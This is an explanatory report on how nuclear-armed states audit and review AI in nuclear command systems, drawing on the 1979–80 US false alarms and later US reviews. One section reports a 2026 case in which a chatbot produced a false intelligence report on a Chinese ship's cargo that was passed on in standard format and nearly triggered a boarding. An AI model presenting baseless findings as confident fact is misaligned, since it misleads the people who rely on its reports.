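# National audits, inspections and safety institutes for AI in nuclear command systems

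## What AI does in nuclear command, and what an inspector would check

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links that warn a state's leaders of an attack, support a decision on nuclear use and carry orders to the forces. Each of the nine nuclear-armed states has its own version, and some are now developing or considering artificial intelligence for these systems or for the intelligence and planning tools that feed them. An inspection regime for this software would have to settle who inside the state examines it, against what standard, and how anyone else would know that they had. No state appears to have published a regime made for this purpose, so the evidence on how one might work has to come from related practice, such as reviews of old false alarms, weapons inspections, advisory committees, laws and arms control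 treaties.

Most of what outsiders know about NC3 concerns the American system, and even that knowledge is partial. In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, Saltini (2025) rates the United States as the most open of the five recognised nuclear powers about AI in this field, but still finds that many gaps have to be filled with informed guesswork. Russia's network, like the American one, is a sprawl of Cold War systems. China's is simpler and has less old hardware, while India and Pakistan place nuclear decisions under collective authorities. In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) conclude that each state faces its own modernisation problems, so an inspector's work would also differ between states.

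### One warning, from sensor to launch crew

The American network has about 250 separate ground, air and space systems, according to an estimate repeated in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the "always/never" requirement that the network has to meet. A presidential launch order must always get through, and a weapon must never go off by accident or without that order. These requirements conflict because almost anything that makes launching easier also makes a mistaken launch easier.

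When a missile is launched, an infrared satellite detects the heat of its motor within minutes. As the missile coasts, ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom begin to track it. Computers compare the readings with preset thresholds and raise an alert automatically. In the US system, as Saltini, Mishra and Reiner explain, they do so only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The military calls this rule "dual phenomenology". The two systems must work on different physical principles, so that a fault that causes a false reading in an infrared sensor should not also cause one in a radar.

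The alert goes to command centres such as the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, where officers check it against other sources. If they find it credible, they bring in the President and senior advisers. Only the President can authorise nuclear use. Advisers can counsel, but they must transmit and carry out the order once the President gives it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on command of nuclear forces. The order then travels as an emergency action message to missile silos, bombers and submarines. US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear operations, can send it from Omaha, and airborne command posts can take over if the ground centres are destroyed.

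All this has to happen while the missile is in flight. The first Soviet intercontinental missile, in 1957, could already reach the continental United States in less than thirty minutes. Detection, cross-checking and gathering advisers all use up part of that time before anyone makes a decision.

### Where AI comes in, and how much of it anyone has shown

Saltini separates the rule-based programs that have been part of NC3 since the Cold War from deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots. Rule-based programs helped to plan launch logistics and to target and guide missiles. They follow instructions that people wrote, and they fail in situations those instructions don't cover. A deep-learning model learns patterns from data and handles far more varied inputs, but it can produce a confident answer that has no basis, and nobody can fully trace how it reached that answer. Inspectors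 can read the rules in a rule-based program, but they mostly have to test a deep-learning model.

Discussion of the newer kind covers three areas. Strategic warning means detecting a possible attack and judging whether it is real. Decision support means combining sensor data, intelligence and the state of one's own forces to give commanders a picture of the situation and a set of options. Adaptive targeting means revising target lists and strike plans as new information arrives, whereas older planning relied on fixed flight profiles. There is much more public evidence for some of these uses than for others.

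Writers have mostly documented automation in nuclear command. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner list algorithms that characterise a threat from raw sensor data, automatic reporting of which forces are ready, software that lays out options for leaders, and programs that compose an emergency action message once a person has decided to send one. They don't show that any of these uses deep learning. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) likewise describes today's early-warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the results.

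Other uses are still in development. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was writing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it was a missile, reducing false tracks. Agahi also reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for technology to combine information from satellites, radar and intelligence and find connections that analysts miss. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that AI was central to modernising NC3. However, Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Their nuclear example of continuing progress is cybersecurity for NC3.

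The rest is supposition, some of it reasonable. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner expect AI to tell warheads from decoys, recommend courses of action within moments and continuously re-rank strike options, and they acknowledge that they inferred this. They think it highly likely that integration of cutting-edge AI has begun, and they cite agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic let US nuclear weapons laboratories and their parent agency try out models. Those agreements are weak evidence, because testing a model in a laboratory is very different from using one in a warning centre. Of the three expected uses, re-ranking strike options, or adaptive targeting, has the least support. Much of the case for it relies on a phrase that does not mention AI, "adaptive nuclear planning", from the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review. The Atlantic Council's *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and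 Communications* (2024) quotes the phrase as one of five NC3 functions.

### Two machine errors that reached people

In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, reported American missiles on their way. There were none. Oko was partly automated and it had malfunctioned, and Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, cite the episode as a warning about immature or poorly tested systems. Stanislav Petrov, the officer who received the alarm, judged it false and did not pass it up the chain as an attack. (The United States had its own false alarms in 1979 and 1980.)

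The second case involves a chatbot. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September 2026, describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), which retells CNN's account, an analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot drew on both open sources and classified signals intelligence, and got the cargo wrong. The analyst went back to AI a second time to write up the answer in the usual format for such reports, then sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military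 aircraft were in the air when officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely and stopped the operation. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war".

The account rests on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon had not commented when the story ran, and neither had US Central Command, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The failure occurred in the intelligence for a conventional operation, not in a nuclear command system. It is relevant to NC3 because the network's first function, monitoring the situation, draws on classified intelligence and open sources as well as on radars and satellites, so a similar false report could enter the network through those sources. A boarding that led to shooting between two nuclear powers would also have put both sides'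 warning systems on higher alert.

Petrov knew that his alarm came from a machine, but the officers who read the ship report saw a document in a familiar format that apparently did not show the chatbot's part in it. The second use of AI involved no analysis, as far as the public account shows, but it may have done as much harm as the first because it took away the readers' reason to be suspicious.

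### Why a human in the loop does not settle it

People caught both errors, which is a reason to keep a human in the loop, meaning that an action cannot go ahead until a person approves it. Several nuclear-armed states have made similar pledges. But in the ship case, the analyst and everyone who read the report and began preparing the boarding were also humans in the loop.

Part of the explanation is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) calls the ship incident an apparent textbook example. It quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, who points out that bad intelligence officers never did question where their data came from. AI makes the source harder for them to see, while making it easier to feel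 confident. *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (Washington Technology, 2026) describes experiments at Wharton in which users of language models spent less and less time scrutinising the answers, and relied even on answers they knew were wrong. Automation bias could erode the kind of doubt Petrov had. Defense One (2026) quotes a warning that experienced analysts may lose the incentive to use the "gut feeling" they need to spot rare exceptions.

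Saltini notes that operators may also trust a system too little, and an officer who has sat through many false alarms could dismiss a true one. Operators therefore need to know how often their particular system is wrong and in what way, because telling them to be sceptical does not solve the problem.

Officials in the ship case were able to go back to the raw intelligence, but in a missile warning, officials would have to make the same check within minutes, alongside everything else. Supporters of AI reasonably argue that software that sorts sensor data faster could give leaders more time, as Su and colleagues acknowledge. Agahi adds that it might recognise a faulty sensor before anyone mistakes the fault for an attack. The benefit depends on what people do with the minutes they save, and Saltini worries that the pace of the machine could turn operators into observers.

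A rule that a person must approve a launch does not cover the tools that earlier shaped that person's understanding of the situation. Saltini makes this point about "adjacent" systems, which are outside NC3 but can still affect whether a crisis escalates. States also have not said which actions a human must control. Su and colleagues find broad agreement that humans should stay in charge of nuclear decisions, but very little agreement on what that covers.

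### What an inspector would need to see

If approval by a person is not enough, an inspector has to look at what information reaches that person and how they can test it. No official checklist is public, so the list below is inferred from the failures above.

- An inventory of AI components, with the version and purpose of each. It should include outside tools whose output flows into NC3, or an analyst's chatbot would never appear on it. This is harder than it sounds: Schuler reports that different US military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces.
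- Data sources, both the material that trained a model and the live feeds it uses. Su and colleagues point out that history offers very few nuclear crises to learn from, so an inspector would want to know how much of the training data came from simulations and who wrote them.
- Test results, covering missed attacks as well as false alarms. A percentage alone says little. Software that mislabels one harmless object in a million, and sees ten thousand objects a day, will report a missile that is not there about every hundred days.
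- Change records. A model that passed its tests in March may be a different model by June, and the records should show who approved the change and whether anyone repeated the tests.
- Operator training, including exercises in which instructors plant a wrong output and count how many operators notice. Attendance sheets would not show that.
- Fallback procedures, with evidence that crews practise them. Saltini finds AI most useful in narrow functions with redundancy and oversight built in, and a backup that nobody has used for two years is a doubtful form of redundancy.
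- Incident logs that include near misses. The public learned of the ship incident months later, from anonymous sources.

In February 2026, a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, and the argument over AI's role shows why the logs matter. Agahi treats the strike as an example of what happens when people rely on AI assessments without verifying them. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and others familiar with the campaign who blame people. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that investigators found that an analyst's note had gone unread and that systems had failed to exchange data. Without a record of what the software displayed, and to whom, outsiders cannot settle how much AI contributed. Keating reports that Palantir, which makes the targeting software,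 later changed it to review its underlying intelligence again before recommending anything. An inspector would want to see changes like this in the records, along with new test results.

The two-sensor rule deserves a separate check because AI could weaken it without anyone removing a sensor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the satellite and radar channels each give a false reading once in a thousand checks. If the faults are independent, both channels go wrong together once in a million checks. Now suppose a single AI model merges their readings, its output raises the alert, and it reports a nonexistent threat once in ten thousand checks. False alerts become about a hundred times as frequent, although both sensors work as well as before. An inspector could find this problem by tracing the path of the data, but not by counting sensors.

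### Who does the checking, and who can require it

People in this field use words like "audit" and "review" loosely for different activities. Each activity would have caught a different part of the ship incident.

| Activity | What it involves | What it might have found in the ship case |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Examining records, designs and test results against a stated standard | No common standard for verifying a chatbot's output |
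| Inspection | A visit to observe equipment, people and procedures directly | Analysts turning chatbot output into standard reports |
| Fail-safe review | A state's comprehensive review of its own nuclear systems, looking for ways to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use | A route from a false report to a nuclear decision |
| Ethics advice | A panel advising a defence ministry on new military technology | Doubts about giving this task to a chatbot at all |
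| Model testing | Trials of an AI model for dangerous abilities and failures, often by a government AI safety institute | How often the model misreads a ship's manifest |

An audit needs a standard to measure against, and some written procedures exist for missile warning. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 111-page Strategic Command instruction from 2011 on missile warning and the detection of nuclear detonations. Newer orders may have replaced it, but an auditor with the current version could check at each step whether a new AI component changes who sees which information and when.

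These measures may be required by a state's own law or by international law, which in practice usually means a treaty, and writers often confuse the two. US law, for example, requires the Department of Defense (since September 2025 also called the Department of War) to assess every year how well NC3 would withstand cyberattack. No treaty obliges the United States to carry out this assessment, so it is voluntary internationally even though it is binding under US law. Congress could repeal the requirement without breaking a promise to Russia or China, and neither government has a right to see the results.

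A treaty may bind a government towards other governments without giving any official at home the authority to enter a command centre and ask for the change records. Verification, or checking that another party has done what it said, is also a problem under both treaties and national law. Saltini notes that even if all five recognised nuclear powers declared that humans would have the final say over nuclear use, there would be no simple way to verify it.

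## Independent US reviews, from the 1979 false alarms to the fail-safe review of 2022–24

The United States has several times asked people outside the chain of command to examine its nuclear warning systems and weapons. Congress pushed for most of these reviews, beginning with two that followed a run of false alarms in 1979 and 1980. The machines involved did not use AI in today's sense, but they gave wrong information to people who had minutes to judge it. The public record of what investigators found and fixed is much fuller for these first two reviews than for the later ones.

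### Six alarms in eight months

Four command posts shared American missile warnings at the time. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, received data from every sensor. The other three received some data directly and the rest through NORAD. They were the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, a backup centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

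*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes three levels of response. Duty officers held a "missile display conference" over any ambiguous reading. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A "missile attack conference" would have added the President, but nobody had ever called one.

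The table below includes a brief alarm on 28 May 1980 that stayed out of the public record for decades. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown described it to President Jimmy Carter in a secret memorandum, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980).

| Date | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine's missile | Threat assessment conference |
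| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack data entered the live computers | Threat assessment conference; fighters and an airborne command post took off |
| 15 March 1980 | Soviet submarines fired four missiles in training, and one appeared to threaten the United States | Threat assessment conference |
| 28 May 1980 | Faulty component at NORAD | None; the false display lasted six seconds |
| 3 June 1980 | The same component | Threat assessment conference; bomber crews started their engines |
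| 6 June 1980 | The same component | Missile display conference; bomber crews started their engines |

During the October alarm, Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, took a call at four in the morning about a missile off the coast of Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that the call left him wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

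On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the President's airborne command post, though the President was not aboard. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the attack was part of the software for testing NORAD's computers and had crossed into the live display for reasons nobody could explain. Newspapers had reported that someone loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

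The June alarms had a simpler cause, a faulty 46-cent chip. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other posts messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, and the count soon jumped to 200. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines.

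SAC telephoned NORAD, where officers had no sign of an attack. Their screens received data by a different route, so they could not see the messages their equipment was sending. Before long the Pentagon's display showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly landed already. Officers at every post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The direct feeds from satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers did not fit any pattern an attack would produce, and each post was seeing a different attack.

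NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration, hoping the fault would recur so that technicians could find the part responsible. It recurred on 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines again. A software change installed after the first alarm should have caught the repeat, but Brown told Carter that it had not done so immediately. An official audit later counted 6 June as a threat assessment conference, while Brown's memorandum and the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, both put it a level lower. Like the November alarm, this one came from testing on the live warning system.

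### What the senators found

On 20 June 1980 the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members, Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, to investigate. They had good access. Hart visited the command centres in the Pentagon and Colorado, and committee staff went to SAC's headquarters. The senators wrote a classified report and a public one, which came out that October.

According to the public version, the posts held 3,703 routine display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, over such things as natural heat sources that looked like a missile's motor. They held another 147, about two a week, over readings that might have meant a threat to North America. NORAD had kept no records before June 1980 of false data from the warning system's own computers and communications equipment, so nobody could give a proper figure, though its spokesmen thought it happened two or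 three times a year. A reviewer today would need that count to judge whether a new AI component had made such errors rarer or more common.

Hart and Goldwater rejected any suggestion that the country had come close to nuclear war. People had recognised the error before anyone took an irrevocable step, and starting bomber engines was a sensible precaution that SAC could easily reverse. The evidence from those two days seems to support their conclusion.

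Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, was less reassured. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the same false alarm could have been far more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. The second was a real possibility, since the Soviet training launch in March, which led to a threat assessment conference, came only eleven weeks before the first June alarm.

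After the officers decided that the data were false, there was "an air of confusion" while they looked for the source. The senators also worried that the officers might not have recognised a real attack that began during that time. Brown had a similar fear, and told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real one.

By the time the senators reported, NORAD and SAC had made four main changes:

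- New programs traced each outgoing message through its preparation, to confirm that it matched the data that had gone in.
- A new display showed NORAD's officers what their equipment was sending to the other posts.
- The test messages no longer had the format of an attack warning.
- SAC's duty officer would, under most conditions, compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's before alerting the crews.

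These changes addressed how a false message had travelled, so they would also have helped against a fault in another chip. During the search for causes, Air Force technicians also checked more than 3,000 wires in over 400 circuits and corrected errors in the wiring and its documentation. None of those errors had caused an alarm, but presumably nobody would have looked for them if there had been no alarm to investigate.

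Four Air Force commands shared responsibility for running the warning system, and in their own recommendations Senators Hart and Goldwater called for one commander to control its resources. They also wanted the people who judged whether an attack was under way to remain separate from those who would respond to it. They objected that NORAD had to buy its computers under the same procurement rules as an office buying payroll machines, which they believed guaranteed outdated equipment.

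### The auditors, and what had happened five years later

Jack Brooks, who chaired the House Committee on Government Operations, read this as an accusation that the procurement rules had caused the alarms. He asked the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, to investigate. Brooks had a stake in the matter, since the law behind the rules was known as the Brooks Act.

The resulting GAO report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), cleared the rules of causing the false alarms. It found no document linking the two and attributed the alarms to faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages. Hart and Goldwater had blamed the rules for old equipment and delay, not for the alarms themselves, so the finding did not quite address their charge.

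GAO had already reported on NORAD's computers three times since 1978, and it explained their condition differently. The system had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions. Eight contractors had worked on it under four separate Air Force contract offices. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had also made NORAD use a standard military computer that was too weak for the job, so NORAD had indefinitely postponed 49 specific warning requirements. GAO recommended exempting NORAD from using the standard machines and opposed the senators' proposal for special purchasing powers.

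Sagan complained more broadly that defence officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless individual rather than admit that the organisation had failed. Both of these outside inquiries did examine the organisation, but they disagreed about the remedy, partly because they addressed different questions. The exact wording of a reviewer's remit therefore matters. The audit was also limited because the auditors had little time, concentrated on NORAD's headquarters, and relied on NORAD's own analyses to judge whether its interim upgrades would be good enough.

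The most concrete improvement was a separate $16 million test centre in Colorado Springs. It reproduced the functions of the system inside the mountain, so engineers could test new software without risk of sending a simulated attack to SAC. AI components would need a similar centre, with recorded sensor data to run through them.

Charles Bowsher, head of the General Accounting Office, updated Congress on the repairs in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (Bowsher, 1985), giving part of his evidence in public and the rest in a closed session. NORAD had built backup routes around the communications equipment, so a single failure there could no longer stop the whole system. The Joint Chiefs had lifted the requirement to use the standard computers in August 1981, but NORAD was still using them four years later. The Defense Department had promised replacements by 1987 but by 1985 expected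 them in 1992 at the earliest.

Other repairs were late. When mains power failed, the warning computers in the mountain could lose electricity for five or six minutes, and the equipment to prevent this was only now due for completion. NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts processed data differently and could reach different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had known about this since 1980 and had removed about half of the differences. A House committee had asked for quarterly progress reports, which a defence official had called "a little much for us to do". Bowsher found no sign that Congress was receiving any. False events were still occurring.

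Bowsher also said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" during the alarms, which is hard to reconcile with the senators' verdict. His account of the repairs is more useful, because it shows how long a known fault can remain unfixed even after two public inquiries. Congress knew about the delays because its auditors went back to check on the repairs.

### The 1990 panel on weapon safety

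The next review concerned the weapons themselves. In 1988, investigators from the Department of Energy, which designs and builds American warheads, found that the W-79 nuclear artillery shell could burst open if struck hard in a sensitive spot, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. In 1990 the government took a short-range nuclear missile off its alert bombers and began modifying some artillery shells. The House Armed Services Committee, joined by its Senate counterpart, asked for an independent review and appointed three senior physicists: Sidney Drell of Stanford, after whom the panel is usually named; John Foster, a former director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory; and Charles Townes of the University of California, Berkeley.

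All three knew the field, and Drell and Townes had advised the government for years. The panel received formal briefings and wrote a classified chapter on individual weapon systems, so its members evidently saw secret design information. Their public report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), distinguishes safety, security and control, which people often confuse. Safety means preventing accidental detonation or the release of radioactive material, security means keeping unauthorised people away from a weapon, and control means preventing its unauthorised use. The panel concentrated on safety and did not examine the command computers.

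The panel's advice on procedure would apply equally well to software. It proposed permanent "Red Teams" from the Departments of Defense and Energy to challenge the design and handling of every weapon. If the teams could not settle a dispute with the designers, they could take it to the two secretaries. A joint advisory committee would oversee the whole system and also report to the secretaries. The panel also wanted an Energy official to chair the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments, whenever it discussed safety, because the military side had tended to put performance first.

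The panel wanted modern electrical safety systems throughout the stockpile. It also wanted bombs and missiles carried by aircraft to have explosives that are harder to set off and plutonium cores that can survive a fire. It asked for an urgent decision on the warhead of the new Trident II submarine missile. That warhead used a more sensitive explosive and sat close to a rocket stage whose fuel could detonate.

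The government had acted on some advice from earlier panels in 1985 and 1988, and had created the Nuclear Weapons Council and a safety committee under it. Yet Drell and his colleagues found that serious problems had gone unattended for at least ten years after people first knew of them. Later in the 1990s, the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group, concluded in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that the government had mostly resolved the Drell panel's concerns, but it credited much of this to the retirement of older weapons. The end of the Cold War would have removed many of those weapons anyway, so it is difficult to say how much the panel achieved.

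### The 1992 committee on fail-safe measures

While the Drell panel examined warheads, the Federal Advisory Committee on Nuclear Failsafe and Risk Reduction examined the command system. Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney chartered it with the backing of Sam Nunn, who then chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, led the failsafe committee.

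The term "fail-safe" came from engineering, and by 1958 the Air Force was applying it to nuclear operations. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) explains that bombers could take off on a warning but would not continue to their targets without a further order. If the radio failed, the bombers returned. Warning software has no such obvious safe default, because a broken program can miss a real attack as easily as it can report a false one.

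Cheney asked the committee whether the command system met the "always/never" requirement, and what could strengthen its safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that Nunn now co-chairs, has pieced together the publicly available information about the committee's answer. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) lists three working groups and five study groups behind the main committee. To protect their independence, these groups took briefings from experts outside government, set up red teams to challenge their reasoning, and considered dissenting views. Berghofer calls the reviewers "semi-independent", meaning they could see classified information but did not work in the nuclear enterprise.

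Only one of the committee's main recommendations, on coded locks for all nuclear weapons at sea, has a clear public history. The locks would prevent crews from firing the weapons without the right code. The Defense Department announced plans for them in 1994 and 1995, and NTI found that the Navy finished adding them to its missile submarines in 1996 or 1997. The department also took some steps to clarify the procedures for emergency action messages.

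The committee also examined devices that would let the United States destroy its own missiles after launch, so that a mistaken strike need not reach its target. Five versions were under discussion, but the public record does not show whether the government adopted any of them. One obvious worry is that an enemy who learned the destruct code could use it to destroy American missiles in flight, although nobody has published the actual reasoning. The committee's proposals for improving the command network itself are almost entirely unknown to the public.

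### The review of 2022–24

Thirty years passed before the next review of this kind, although the armed services routinely inspect individual nuclear units. Nunn and his co-chair at NTI, the former Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz, began campaigning for one in early 2020. Congress required it in Section 1644 of the yearly defence policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022. The Secretary of Defense had to set up an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of American nuclear weapons and their supporting systems. This obligation came from US law alone, as no treaty required the review.

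NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* quotes the scope that the Biden administration announced in October 2022, which covered nuclear weapons, NC3 and the systems for "integrated tactical warning/attack assessment". Those warning systems are the successors to the NORAD computers of 1980. The aim was to find ways to prevent unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken use, including use after a false warning. NTI wanted experts from private industry and science to contribute, and wanted the recommendations to cover steps with other nuclear powers as well as at home.

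Very little is public about what followed. Neither NTI nor Berghofer names anyone who served on the review, and neither account shows that it examined AI. The statute cited new threats in "the cyber, space, and information warfare domains" as the reason for the review, and NTI's description gives cyber as its example of a risky modern technology. The reviewers could have covered AI under either heading, since machine-learning software for missile warning was already in development by 2024. An analyst's chatbot, like the one behind the false report on the Chinese ship, would probably have been outside their scope.

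NTI states that the fail-safe review ended in 2024 and that Congress was briefed on the results, but Berghofer, writing in October 2025, assumed that Congress had not yet been briefed. NTI is probably right, since it worked with Congress on the mandate and Berghofer was only assuming. Outsiders cannot identify any change that resulted from the review, and Berghofer noted that the Trump administration had made no public statement about it or about what it would do with the findings.

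### A review that needs no treaty

NTI argues that every nuclear-armed state should conduct its own fail-safe review. A state can do this without reaching an agreement with other governments or exchanging secrets with them. Arms control requires governments to agree on limits and ways of checking them, a process that can take years and can collapse when relations sour. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* gives examples of safeguards that a review might examine, including coded locks, physical switches that prevent detonation, and the rule that no one can launch a weapon alone.

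The argument has become more attractive as the alternatives have weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed outcome, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) records. (Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is less gloomy about AI, and thinks that nuclear uses of it may be one of the easier subjects for an international agreement.)

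NTI's proposal is also in each government's own interest. No government wants its weapons to go off by accident, so each has a reason to look for faults even if its rivals refuse to. But a military that worries about a surprise attack may leave some faults unrepaired, because fixing them would make a launch slower or less certain.

No other nuclear-armed state seems to have fully adopted the idea. Berghofer found that of the nine, only the United States was known to have carried out comprehensive reviews, and in September 2026 NTI was still calling for every nuclear-armed state to conduct them. Since 2023 NTI and its partner networks in Europe and Asia have held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan. Russia, Israel and North Korea are not on that list, although a former Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, signed a joint appeal for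 such reviews in 2023. In 2025 the Stockholm Initiative, a group of states without nuclear weapons, recommended regular reviews in a paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members.

The term "fail-safe" is part of the difficulty because it does not translate easily into Chinese or Russian. The Chinese scholar Zhu Junwei has written a paper on possible translations. French officials tend to reject the term because they regard their system of controls, which French law describes publicly, as particular to France. In Britain, Lord Browne, a former defence secretary who supports the campaign, asked the government in March 2023 whether it would hold a review like the American one. Berghofer found no further attempt to discuss it in Parliament.

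### Three assumptions that AI may break

In September 2026 NTI called for a new generation of reviews that would cover AI. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), by senior director Isabelle Williams, identifies three assumptions behind earlier safety reviews that may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central to decisions, and that engineers can test a technology well enough before anyone relies on it.

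The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 show that, on two of the three points, the old systems were less dependable than Williams implies. NORAD's equipment did not behave as intended, and testing could not always reproduce the faults. Engineers could not recreate the November 1979 failure, and Brown reported that the suspect chip would not fail again when tested.

The biggest difference is that a deep-learning model's errors may look plausible, because the model has learned what a plausible attack looks like. The false data of June 1980 were recognisably wrong. The numbers were random, each screen showed a different attack, and 220 missiles were shown as having landed when no one had noticed any impacts. If one model supplied all the command posts, they would also see the same mistake, and officers would lose the disagreement between screens that helped them in 1980. Reviewers would then have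 to ask how often the model made mistakes that an experienced officer could not spot, a question that did not arise with a faulty chip.

In June 1980, officers' judgement was useful because they could check NORAD's messages independently, against displays that came straight from the sensors. Williams asks what human control means if leaders depend on AI-produced assessments, or if AI has sped events up so much that people need it to keep pace. A review that covered AI would therefore need to establish which raw feeds were still on the officers' screens, and whether the officers had time to look at them.

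AI may weaken the assumption about testing more unevenly than the others. Software is in one respect easier to examine than a loose chip, because engineers can copy a model exactly and run the copy a million times in a place like the Colorado Springs test centre. But they have very few real attacks to test it on, and a model that passes on simulated data may still fail on an event that nobody thought to simulate. NTI also points out that commercial firms develop most advanced AI. After the 1980 alarms, Honeywell checked all the equipment it had supplied for NORAD's warning system, but a review panel today might need training records that belong to a company and cover far more than the military version of its product.

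Three physicists could cover warhead safety in 1990, but a panel on AI would need experts in both advanced models and nuclear operations. Williams observes that the people who build the models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear officials do not understand the models. Some panel members would need clearance for secrets they had never handled before. The panel would have to meet more often than once in thirty years, because the software it examined could be obsolete before its report was finished. It would also need a wider scope than the 2022–24 review. NTI lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting among the places where AI could influence a nuclear decision, and much of that work happens outside the systems that the review covered.

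### Who would believe a secret review?

If a government reviews its own nuclear systems, keeps the findings secret and then announces that all is well, its rivals have no reason to believe it. The American record supports this objection. Large parts of the 1992 report are still classified, and NTI found that censors had removed an entire paragraph on measures to reduce the risk of war with China.

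The secrecy was deliberate in 1980 too. Brown promised Carter that the Pentagon would be "brutally honest internally" about the false alarms while fixing them with "a minimum of publicity". He wanted to protect American confidence in the warning system and Soviet respect for it.

Within days of the first press reports of the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had written secretly to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by reports that nobody had told America's top leaders about the alarm. Hard-liners in Washington won the argument over how to answer, and the American reply called parts of his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". The reply did not satisfy the Soviet government, according to the National Security Archive.

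NTI's supporters can reply that the main purpose of a review is to find and repair faults, and that repairs work whether or not anyone abroad hears about them. The coded locks on American submarines are the best example. If one ever prevents an unauthorised launch, it will protect people in Russia or China who never read the 1992 report. This is a good answer for accidents, but it does much less for a crisis, when each side has to guess whether the other's warning system is reliable and will not be reassured by safeguards it does not believe in.

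Berghofer's second reply is to publish more. Governments could explain which bodies check their systems, how often they do it and to whom they report, without revealing any weakness an enemy could use. France already describes its controls in its defence code and reports on them to parliament. Berghofer suggests that France and Britain write such an account for other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that the five recognised nuclear powers begin by agreeing on a glossary.

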